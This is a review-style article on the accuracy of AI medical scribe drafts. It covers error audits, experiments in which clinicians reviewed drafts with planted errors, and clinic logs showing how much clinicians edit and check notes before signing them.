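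Most of the errors probably arose in drafting rather than in speech recognition. The paid products' transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of these, fewer than three per visit, reached it. All five products got the same 35.8% of the key facts right and the same 4.3% wrong, while results for the rest varied by product. Most of the missing information was therefore audible, since at least one product recorded it. Because the products failed on different facts, it is also hard to give clinicians a general list of what to check.

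### The 2026 audit of three products

Fox and colleagues tested newer products on a much larger sample of 142 consultations: 57 recorded UK primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. One of the three products received transcripts and wrote two versions of each note, while the other two listened to audio. None had access to a patient record.

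Checking 565 notes line by line would have taken many clinicians, since the GPT-4 audit had needed 50 doctors for 450 notes. Fox's team instead used AI models for most of the work and spent about $530 on model fees.

The first stage, discovery, was meant to find as many candidate errors as possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, looking for one named type of error on each of eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 candidates and rated 5,898 important enough to keep.

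The second stage, adversarial verification, was meant to remove doubtful candidate errors. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a candidate if they could reasonably defend the note. A candidate survived if both models kept it, and a third model decided when they disagreed. About one in ten candidates survived, 618 in total. Several passes could find the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

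The human checks were small. The lead author, a physician, and a clinician with no other part in the study each reviewed a set of candidates without being told which had survived. The lead author agreed that 20 of 21 surviving candidates were real errors, and the clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate set. But both also saw candidates that the models had rejected, 13 in total, and judged every one to be a real error. Accepting 45 of 46 candidates could mean that nearly all were real, or that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags.

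The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One draft gave half the paracetamol dose the clinician had specified. Another listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the draft recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor relying on the draft might later have withheld it.

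Some of the clearest fabrications appeared in drafts of telephone consultations. In ten consultations where the transcript shows that no examination took place, two of the products recorded parts of the patient's account as physical examination findings. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The draft still had an examination section describing the patient's rash, and anyone reading it later would think a clinician had seen it. Fox and colleagues do not know how many of their other consultations took place by telephone, so they give no rate for this error.

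Other drafts recorded plans as completed actions. One listed an electrocardiogram as done when the clinic still had to book it, and another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. In one visit, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two products recorded the thumb splint as applied.

The test conditions caused some of the errors. With no patient record, the software sometimes made up a name or sex that the audio did not supply. One draft described a man who gave his name as John Smith as a 32-year-old woman. Another called a patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. Products also converted "yesterday" into a calendar date, based on the day of the test. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. This is only a rough guide to how a scribe connected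 to the record would perform, because the record might not prevent all of these errors and could contradict the conversation in other ways.

The 31.3% also depends on the mix of visits and products. Among the recorded UK consultations, 43.4% of notes had an error, compared with 28.3% for the US visits and less than 20% for the scenarios the team wrote. The product that worked from transcripts supplied half of the notes and had the lowest error rate, at 21.3%, while the two that worked from audio had rates of 40.4% and 42.3%. The researchers warn against ranking the products, partly because of this difference in input. A clinic using an audio-based product might expect an error rate closer to 40% than 31% by the same standard, though real visits are longer and messier than these.

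The study comes from Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so its authors have a commercial interest in concluding that scribes need careful evaluation. They used no Composo product in the measurements, and they released their prompts, findings and code. They did not name the three products or publish the notes, so nobody outside the team can check the figures for each product.

### How strict the reviewer is

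Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on their instructions. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge every candidate again from the same evidence, this time under a more lenient instruction. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate if the note was at all defensible or if the model was unsure. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

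| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of verified candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. The result also depended on the model, and with GPT-5.5 alone the figure in the paper's title would have been closer to one note in two. The lenient review kept every error that the full panel had verified and added 889 more, so the standards did not conflict.

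Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a documentation vendor, reported a similar swing in a preprint. The share of content flagged in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported statements instead of errors.

These rates suit different purposes, and none is the true one. The lenient rate is the better guide to how much editing a conscientious clinician faces, since she will want to correct small errors too. If it is right, she has something to fix in nearly every draft. The strict rate is probably a better guide to clear errors that matter, although the two clinicians' verdicts on the 13 rejected candidates suggest that it omits some real ones. A hospital also cannot multiply a draft error rate from one standard by a catch rate from another. If clinicians correct 80% of obvious errors, for instance, the hospital still knows very little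 about how often they correct the minor errors that make up most of the 96.5%.

The standard also affects which kinds of error seem common. Omissions made up 83% and 54% of the errors in the two products that Biro and colleagues tested, but only 23.1% of the verified errors in the 2026 audit. A model instructed to defend the note can nearly always generate an argument that a missing fact wasn't needed. The panel verified 24.6% of the candidates from the fabrication search but only 6.1% of those from the omission search. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, perhaps under a heading where no clinician would look for it.

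The audit probably undercounts omissions for another reason, since Fox's team reports in a companion paper that AI judges are close to chance at noticing missing content. The low share of omissions among the errors it found is therefore weak evidence that newer scribes leave out less. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that physicians reported for their own drafts in the Davis pilot, according to Taylor. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two studies judged omissions in very different ways.

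### Are notes written by people any better?

An AI draft that contains an error may still be better than the note it replaces. Doctors also forget things, and they sometimes record examinations out of habit without having done them. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the average human-written note has one error and four omissions. Their own GPT-4 drafts averaged 0.4 fabricated sentences and 3.8 omissions. These slightly lower counts may not mean the drafts were better, because different people judged the two sets of notes, and changing the judge can move a count by far more than these differences.

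Studies that give both kinds of note to the same judges are more useful. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) had specialists compare notes from 97 real visits without knowing who or what had written them. The specialists flagged fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness and organisation, and the physicians' notes for brevity and consistency. The physicians' notes had a slightly higher average quality score (4.25 against 4.20 out of 5), but the specialists preferred the AI note more often (47% to 39%).

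The researchers work for or have ties to Suki, whose scribe wrote the AI notes. The 11-point difference in fabrications goes against their interest, which makes it more believable. The 20% rate for the physicians' notes is harder to interpret. The physicians wrote from recordings of visits they had not attended, so they could not have added anything they remembered from the room. Some of them may have filled gaps with standard phrases, or the specialists may have counted reasonable inferences as fabrications. If the specialists were too strict with both kinds of note, both percentages are too high, but the AI notes still did worse. Only one physician wrote the notes for each of the five specialties, so a single careless writer could have shifted the result.

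A study for the US Veterans Health Administration, led by Ashok Reddy, compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of five acted primary-care visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, who did not know where the notes came from, scored the human notes higher in every case. The gap was widest for a patient with acute back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner, a journal for clinicians in US government health services. The gaps were also wider when there was background noise or the speaker wore a medical mask.

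But the clinicians in that study wrote their notes outside the clinic, from a recording, with no next patient to see. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient service, compared AI notes with notes clinicians wrote in ordinary practice. Across 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy and much lower on thoroughness. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle anything, but the difference between the two studies makes sense. People can write a more complete note than the software when they have time and a recording, but they leave things out in a busy clinic.

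Quality scores are also a poor substitute for error counts, because a well-organised note can score highly even if it leaves out an allergy. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated the notes from all six scribes they tested as good to excellent but still found persistent omissions.

Notes written by people also contain errors, and their error rate may not be much lower than that of AI drafts. The best guess from these studies is that AI drafts are more complete than notes written in a hurry but contain more made-up content. Even if the two had the same number of errors, the risks could differ. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, point out that a person may briefly lose attention, while software doesn't tire but may invent a medication and present it as fact. They add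 that burnout and overload already cause errors, which scribes might reduce.

### Which errors would reach a patient?

The comparison that matters to a hospital is between a clinician's own note and an AI draft she has corrected. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that the Veterans study did not look at edited notes, and that she knew of no research that did. Fox and colleagues did not measure sign-off either. They suspect that fluent errors, such as an invented date, are easy to miss, but describe this as an inference.

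The audit's severity grades don't measure the risk an error poses after review. An AI model graded 476 of the verified findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. These included the false aspirin allergy and 79 of the 93 findings about an invented name or sex. A clinician would probably notice at once if a draft called John Smith a woman, and a connected record would usually have the right details anyway. The false allergy is much riskier after review because it looks like any other allergy entry and could stay in the record for years.

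An error in a draft harms a patient only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it before the patient or another doctor notices. The acted visits involved no real patients, so their harm ratings are guesses by clinicians or models about what might have followed.

Asking clinicians to read the same drafts hints at how much they miss but does not give a catch rate. In another vendor preprint that Fox and colleagues cite, Bergman and colleagues report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians without its help found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have overlooked most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that were not errors. In a separate study by Bergman's group, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure a catch rate,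 researchers need undisputed errors, and the simplest way to get them is to plant them in the drafts.

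## Experiments with planted errors

A researcher can measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors in some drafts, mixing these with sound drafts, and asking clinicians to review the whole set as they would at work. She then compares each finished text with her list of planted errors. If ten clinicians each see five planted errors and correct 30 of the 50, the catch rate is 60%.

A researcher who plants errors in a draft doesn't need auditors to agree on what was wrong with it. She can also change one thing at a time, such as adding a link to the transcript. But her result depends on the errors she chose. Spotting a misspelt drug name takes different abilities from noticing that an allergy is missing, and the software may rarely make either mistake.

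### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment. A patient portal is a secure website where patients can write to their doctors. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 invented patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors.

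Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts with planted errors. One misspelt the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. The catch rate for a single error was therefore 25% to 35%. Only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one physician corrected all four. If 10% of drafts contained an error and reviewers caught one-third of them, 6.7% of texts would still be wrong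 after review, compared with 2% at the 80% catch rate in the earlier example.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in, so a hospital can't treat edits as proof of careful review.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload, 75% thought they were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate. Of the 15 physicians who thought the drafts were safe, at least 14 had just sent a reply containing an error. The researchers suspect that the 14 error-free drafts made the physicians less watchful.

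Physicians didn't need a recording or a good memory to catch any of these errors. The child's symptoms were in the message, and a primary care physician should know what they can mean. The experiment therefore tested careful reading and clinical judgement under easier conditions than reviewing a visit note that leaves out something the patient said. It also counted only corrections, so a physician who noticed the misspelt drug name and decided it didn't matter would count as having missed it. Physicians are unlikely to have left the blood clot error uncorrected for that reason.

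### Writing, editing or instructing

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) shows what reviewers do with drafts that are mostly right. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch them. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing GPT-4o's draft directly, or typing instructions for the model to change its draft. Three different doctors answered each question, one by each method, which gave 432 answers.

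| | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
| Drafts changed | no draft | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | no draft | 50.2 seconds | 85.3 seconds |
| Harmful ratings from other doctors | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing saved time only on the drafts that doctors left unchanged, as the second and third rows show. Doctors who changed a draft by hand took about as long as those who wrote the answer from scratch. The unchanged drafts took about 21 seconds each, which was enough time to read them, since the answers averaged roughly 335 characters, or perhaps 60 words.

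Some doctors disagreed with a draft but let it stand. One normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Others corrected clear mistakes in their own specialty. For example, one draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. One doctor, who was editing the draft directly, changed the answer to yes, and another, who was giving instructions, had the sentence removed.

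The doctors rated instructing the model as the least demanding method, mentally and physically, but it introduced a new kind of error. Sharma and colleagues found that the model did not carry out five of the doctors' 134 instructions as intended. For example, when told to remove the third sentence of an answer, it deleted the second. The interface showed additions in green and deletions in struck-through red, which helped the doctors notice and fix these errors. Direct editing introduced informal phrasing, punctuation errors or bad grammar in nine answers, but these were unlikely to mislead anyone about their treatment.

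Doctors still rated the answers written from scratch worst for accuracy, completeness and harm. These answers averaged only 90 characters. One, replying to a question about resting after surgery, told patients to resume their daily activities, and the raters considered it potentially harmful. Reviewers can therefore catch few of the errors in drafts and still send better replies overall, provided the drafts are good enough.

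### Radiology and discharge drafts

Radiologists have an advantage over most reviewers because they have the image open as they report on it. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started half of the reports from a standard template and the other half from a simulated AI draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in the drafts for half of the scans.

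The drafts cut the median time per report from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in the reports that began as drafts and 0.38 in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Acosta and colleagues do not say how many planted errors survived. An average of 0.27 comes to about eight errors in 30 reports, while roughly 15 of the drafts started with at least one planted error. Unless many of the planted errors were trivial, the readers must have removed a good share of them. Several members of the team work for a company that sells AI to radiologists, and one co-founded it.

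*RadMatch* (2026), a paper on scoring radiology reports automatically, gives a better estimate. Four radiologists read reports without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted in each, and logged every error they found. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. If the average number of planted errors was the middle of each range, they found roughly 87%, 77% and 70% of them. They rarely raised false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

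For discharge notes, the evidence is one accidental error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians worked from the same AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the fabrication, and the least experienced left it in. The drafts also had six omissions, but when the physicians wrote those notes without the AI drafts, they left out the same items 58% of the time. An item that an auditor counts as an omission may therefore be one that most doctors would not have bothered to write down.

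| Study | Reviewer's task | Known errors found or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Portal messages, as PcMED Project reports | Edit and send replies | About 33% |
| *RadMatch* | Search reports for errors and log them | Roughly 70% to 87% |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | Finish discharge notes from drafts | One fabrication, by 5 of 6 physicians |

The large gap between the first two rows is probably due partly to the task. The radiologists only had to find errors, while the primary care physicians had to send replies. But the studies also differ in specialty, material and type of error, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

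### Notes from the clinician's own visits

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in notes of clinicians' own visits and counted how many remained after the clinicians reviewed and signed them. This review, which almost every AI scribe relies on, therefore has no measured catch rate. In October 2026, Raka and colleagues reported the same gap for trainees.

The closest experiment is Talwalkar (2026), *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, which studied 47 first-year medical students at Yale. Each student examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. They then received an AI scribe's note of the same visit, which they could use to revise their own. Raters scored both versions without knowing which one they were reading.

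Scores barely changed on nine of the ten parts of the note. On the tenth, the chief complaint, which states why the patient came, the average fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100. The raters required the duration of the symptom there for full marks, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave it. Some students had apparently replaced their own fuller line with the software's shorter one, although they had been in the room and had already written the duration down. With ten comparisons and a p-value of .05, the drop could be due to chance. More than half of the students also said that the AI note left out important details.

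Talwalkar thinks writing first may have protected the rest of the note. Clinicians who use a scribe do not write first, because the scribe is meant to save them that work.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give experienced clinicians the exercise that Raka and colleagues propose for students, which uses acted visits and planted errors. Half the clinicians could review the notes immediately and half that evening, and the researchers could count omissions separately from false statements. Acted visits would be safer than planting errors in real patients' notes, where any missed error could enter the record.

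### How far the measured rate carries over

The portal experiment's catch rate of one-third could be too high or too low for ordinary practice.

Errors were probably far more common in the experiment, where four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained one, than they are in real drafts. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that physicians in the Davis pilot rated 5.3% of 356 visit notes as containing an error that could cause serious or imminent harm if uncorrected. That is about one note a day for a doctor with 20 daily visits. Those physicians may have overlooked some errors, and visit notes are not portal messages, but the fourfold difference is large enough that errors are probably still rarer in real drafts. The experiment therefore probably overstates the catch rate in practice, since people miss a larger share of rare targets. People also usually take more care when they know that researchers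 will look at their work, which would inflate the catch rate further.

The invented patients probably had the opposite effect, because nobody could come to harm and the physicians had no history with the person writing. A doctor who already knew that a child had diabetes would have thought of ketoacidosis sooner.

The portal reviewers had no visit to remember, and that matters more for visit notes. A clinician knows her own decisions, so the portal result probably understates how often she would catch errors in the diagnosis and the plan. For details she heard only in passing, it may be about right or even too high. Omissions are even harder to predict, because the portal drafts left out advice that the patient's message called for, while a visit note can leave out a fact that appears nowhere on the page.

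Small samples make the catch rate imprecise, though they don't bias it in either direction. When five of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 11% to 47%. Four errors are an even smaller sample, and a different four could have given a very different average. Researchers can also misjudge how serious the errors they plant are. The *RadMatch* team meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the added findings they caught to be insignificant. If reviewers sometimes leave harmless errors alone on purpose, an experiment will understate how many serious errors they catch.

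One-third is a reasonable working estimate of the catch rate for replies to patients, with a wide margin of error. It also suggests that the catch rate for visit notes could be far below 80%.

### Highlighting, source links and training

None of these studies compared how often reviewers caught planted errors with and without a remedy. In the chest CT experiment, the software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. All the drafts had highlighting, so its effect is unknown. The highlighting also could not have marked a finding the draft left out.

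Hospitals have started to add source links anyway. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that residents at the New York health system edited a smaller share of AI-generated hospital summaries, and that senior physicians then flagged more inaccuracies in them. The hospital responded by linking every fact in a summary to its source.

An experiment on diagnostic questions gives some reason for caution about links to sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw an AI's answer with citations to medical literature, judged whether the citations supported it, and then answered again. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in only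 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the AI, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no support.

The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may have produced both the convincing citations and the physicians' uncertainty. A transcript is also easier to check than a textbook, but a link to a transcript can still mislead in the same way. If a draft lists a husband's anxiety tablets as his wife's, the link leads to a real passage about anxiety tablets, and the reader has to notice who was speaking.

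The evidence on training is also indirect. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those offered advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered sound advice. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

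Clinical experience seems to give some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Judging an ambiguous image is harder than checking a drug name, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in notes. But they suggest, as does the case of the one fabricated splint, that a senior doctor's review before signing will catch more errors than a trainee's.

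## Trials, logs and surveys from clinics that use AI drafts

A clinic can't plant errors in its patients' notes, so it can't measure what share of errors clinicians catch, as an experiment can. It has software logs of what clinicians changed and how long they took, and it can ask them what they noticed. These sources cover hundreds of thousands of real notes and show a good deal about how much time clinicians have to look for errors, but little about how many errors reach the medical record.

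### The Davis pilot

The 31 physicians in the Davis pilot were volunteers who chose when to use the scribe. They created 7,545 notes with it in July and August 2024, ranging from 10 to 809 per physician. Taylor asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, 10 on each of two days. The median physician rated 11, despite regular reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

That produced 356 rated drafts, or 4.7% of the total. Physicians reported omissions in 18% of them, fabrications in 11.5%, accidental inclusions in 9.3% and bias in 1.1%. Most errors were mild or moderate, and 68% of the drafts had no error that posed more than a negligible risk. But 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error that the physician rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for severity. Omissions were more common than fabrications overall, but nine drafts had a serious fabrication and seven had a serious omission.

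If the unrated drafts were similar to the rated ones, about 400 of the 7,545 contained a potentially serious error. Physicians who caught one-third of these, as in the portal experiment, would have signed about 270 notes with such an error. If they had caught 80%, they would have signed about 80. The pilot did not audit the signed notes, so nobody knows which figure is closer.

The 5.3% may be too low, because it includes only the errors that physicians noticed in drafts of their own visits. Self-rating measures something like e × c rather than e, so a low result can mean that the drafts were good or that the readers missed many errors. If these physicians noticed only half of the serious errors, the true rate was nearly 11%. They would probably miss the same errors when signing drafts as when rating them. Taylor suggests that future studies have several people compare each draft with a transcript.

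### What an unedited note can mean

The scribe's vendor also calculated how much of each note the physicians had changed, dividing the number of words they inserted, deleted or replaced by the number of words in the final note. Because of technical problems, it could supply this figure for only 960 individual notes, 97% of them from family practice or internal medicine. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in these notes and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

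The log doesn't show why a note went unedited. The note may have been correct, or nobody may have read it. A physician may also have read it closely and missed an error, or noticed a flaw and decided it wasn't worth fixing.

The Davis figures suggest many drafts didn't need correcting. Physicians reported nothing worse than a negligible error in 68% of the drafts they rated, but they left only 14.9% of notes unedited. Unless the two samples were very different, physicians edited many drafts they considered sound. The unedited notes could all have come from sound drafts, but the figures don't prove that they did.

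Heavy editing is not a reliable sign of errors either. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated. Yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with edit data, about four times the median in family practice. They may have been rewriting the drafts in their own style or adding findings they had not said aloud.

Counting words also ignores how much each word matters. In a 500-word note, inserting "no" before "chest pain" changes 0.2% of the text, while pasting in a standard 50-word paragraph changes 10%. A hospital that uses the percentage to measure how carefully physicians review drafts would give a much better score to the physician who pasted in the paragraph.

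Two other health systems have reported how many notes clinicians left unedited. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii for three months. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from April 2024 to October 2025 at Capio, a large health-care provider in Sweden.

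| Source | Notes | Left unedited | How the researchers knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 960 | 14.9% | Vendor's comparison of draft and final note |
| Harvey and colleagues | 494 | 21.1% | Clinicians' own reports |
| Sanmark and colleagues | 376,596 | 36.7% | No edit recorded inside the scribe |

The Swedish figure is the highest and the hardest to interpret. Clinicians there edit the draft in the scribe and then transfer it to the patient's record. Users told Sanmark and colleagues that clinicians transferred some unedited drafts and left them unchanged, transferred others and edited them in the record, and discarded others because they wrote the note from scratch. The system logs which drafts clinicians transfer, but the researchers did not have that information for individual notes. The product requires a review period before transfer, which gives clinicians time to read the draft but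 doesn't show whether they read it.

The wide range among the Davis physicians also seems to be typical. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that how much clinicians edited varied more than their specialties could explain, with a small group editing very little and another editing heavily. A hospital's average can therefore look healthy while a few clinicians sign nearly every draft unchanged. Those clinicians may have simple visits and good drafts, but finding out would require an audit of their signed notes.

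### What clinicians change

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The clinicians worked in 33 specialties and used two commercial scribes. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 edits of a sentence or more and labelled each with one or more subjects.

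Most edits concerned clinical facts. Of all edits, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Changes to terminology (11.6%) and to tone or certainty (7.2%) were much less common. One draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Another listed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, which the clinician replaced with a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test.

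Guo and colleagues had no recordings, so they could not tell whether a draft had been wrong or whether the clinician's version was right. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. The study therefore describes the changes clinicians made, but it does not prove that they catch many factual errors and has no information about the errors they miss.

Many factual edits probably add information that nobody said aloud during the visit. In the Australian outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, one consultant said that doctors give patients only the outline of a scan result, while the family doctor who reads the note wants the precise terms. Clinicians in specialties that rely heavily on a patient's history said they routinely drew on older records that nobody read out.

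That trial compared 21 of the scribe's drafts with the final notes and found an average text-overlap score of 58%, meaning that a little over half of the wording matched. The trial's summary incorrectly describes this score as the share of outputs that clinicians accepted without modification. In one pair that scored above the average, the draft's plan included an instruction to avoid antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The clinician kept that line but added that the patient should continue a daily dose of amoxicillin until surgery. A reader of the unedited draft could reasonably have stopped the drug.

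Guo and colleagues report in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) that when clinicians replaced part of an AI draft, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". These edits are useful because a note that presents a tentative diagnosis as settled can mislead the next doctor, and only the clinician who made the diagnosis knows how sure she was.

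*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) provides direct evidence that reviewers add faults as well as remove them. It found stigmatising language in 21.4% of draft sections and in 24.0% of the same sections after clinicians had edited them. The difference is small, and stigmatising language is a different problem from a wrong dose.

### Does editing decline with use?

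Editing did not decline over time in the Swedish logs, which are the best available test of whether clinicians edit less as they come to trust a scribe. Sanmark and colleagues compared each clinician's first two months with the rest of the study. Among notes with edits, the median editing time was 84.0 seconds at first and 84.5 seconds later. The share of notes without edits was 42.4% at first and 41.2% later. These figures don't match the overall ones (93 seconds and 36.7%), so the researchers may have calculated them by clinician rather than by note.

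This is evidence against the fear that clinicians start out diligent and soon stop editing the drafts, but it is weaker evidence that they keep catching errors. They can go on shortening sentences and adding their own findings at the same rate while paying less attention to what the draft got wrong, much as the students kept searching the circuit boards but noticed fewer defects.

The setting may also have helped. Clinicians had about five hours of training before the measurements began, and managers could see how often they edited and transferred drafts. The study could also have missed an early drop in care during the training. Some of the study's authors have ties to the scribe's vendor, although a researcher without such ties did the statistical analysis.

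The residents at NYU Langone, by contrast, did edit fewer of their AI-generated summaries. They are less experienced than the general practitioners who made up two-thirds of the Swedish users, and a summary of a hospital stay covers events its author may not have seen. Both accounts could be right. Taylor recommends that hospitals track the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time, since a sudden change would at least give them a reason to investigate.

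### The minutes available for checking

Hospitals buy AI scribes partly to save time, but reviewing the drafts uses up some of the time saved. In a study of 8,581 clinicians at five centres, those who adopted a scribe saved 13 minutes of record time per eight scheduled hours, or about 50 seconds a visit if they saw 16 patients. That figure already accounts for whatever review the clinicians do now. If a hospital asked them to spend one more minute checking each note, the extra 16 minutes would exceed the saving by three minutes.

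The calculation assumes a draft for every visit. If adopters used the scribe for only a third of their visits, the 13 minutes saved would amount to about two and a half minutes per draft, and an extra minute of checking would use up less than half of that. Partial use is common. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 outpatient physicians, those given a scribe used it in roughly 30% of visits.

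The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and had three groups. One used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the product that had dropped the specialist check, another used a scribe called Nabla, and the third, the control group, worked as usual. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% with DAX, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the larger reduction saves only about 40 seconds on a seven-minute note.

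Clinicians in Hawaii did somewhat better. Harvey and colleagues found that among the 45 who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes, time in notes fell from 7.14 to 5.63 minutes per appointment, a saving of 13.6 minutes a day. But this before-and-after comparison had no control group and covered only the most frequent users, who probably liked the scribe because it suited their work.

In emergency departments, finishing an AI draft took about as long as finishing a conventional note. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared both kinds of note completed by the same 164 clinicians across 14 departments. The median difference in active editing time was 0.17 minutes (95% confidence interval −1.00 to +1.55). They measured editing time only after a first draft existed, which excluded the time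 clinicians spent composing their own notes. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI note, and the AI scribe may well have saved them time at that earlier stage. Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess accuracy, so their results don't show whether the editing corrected errors.

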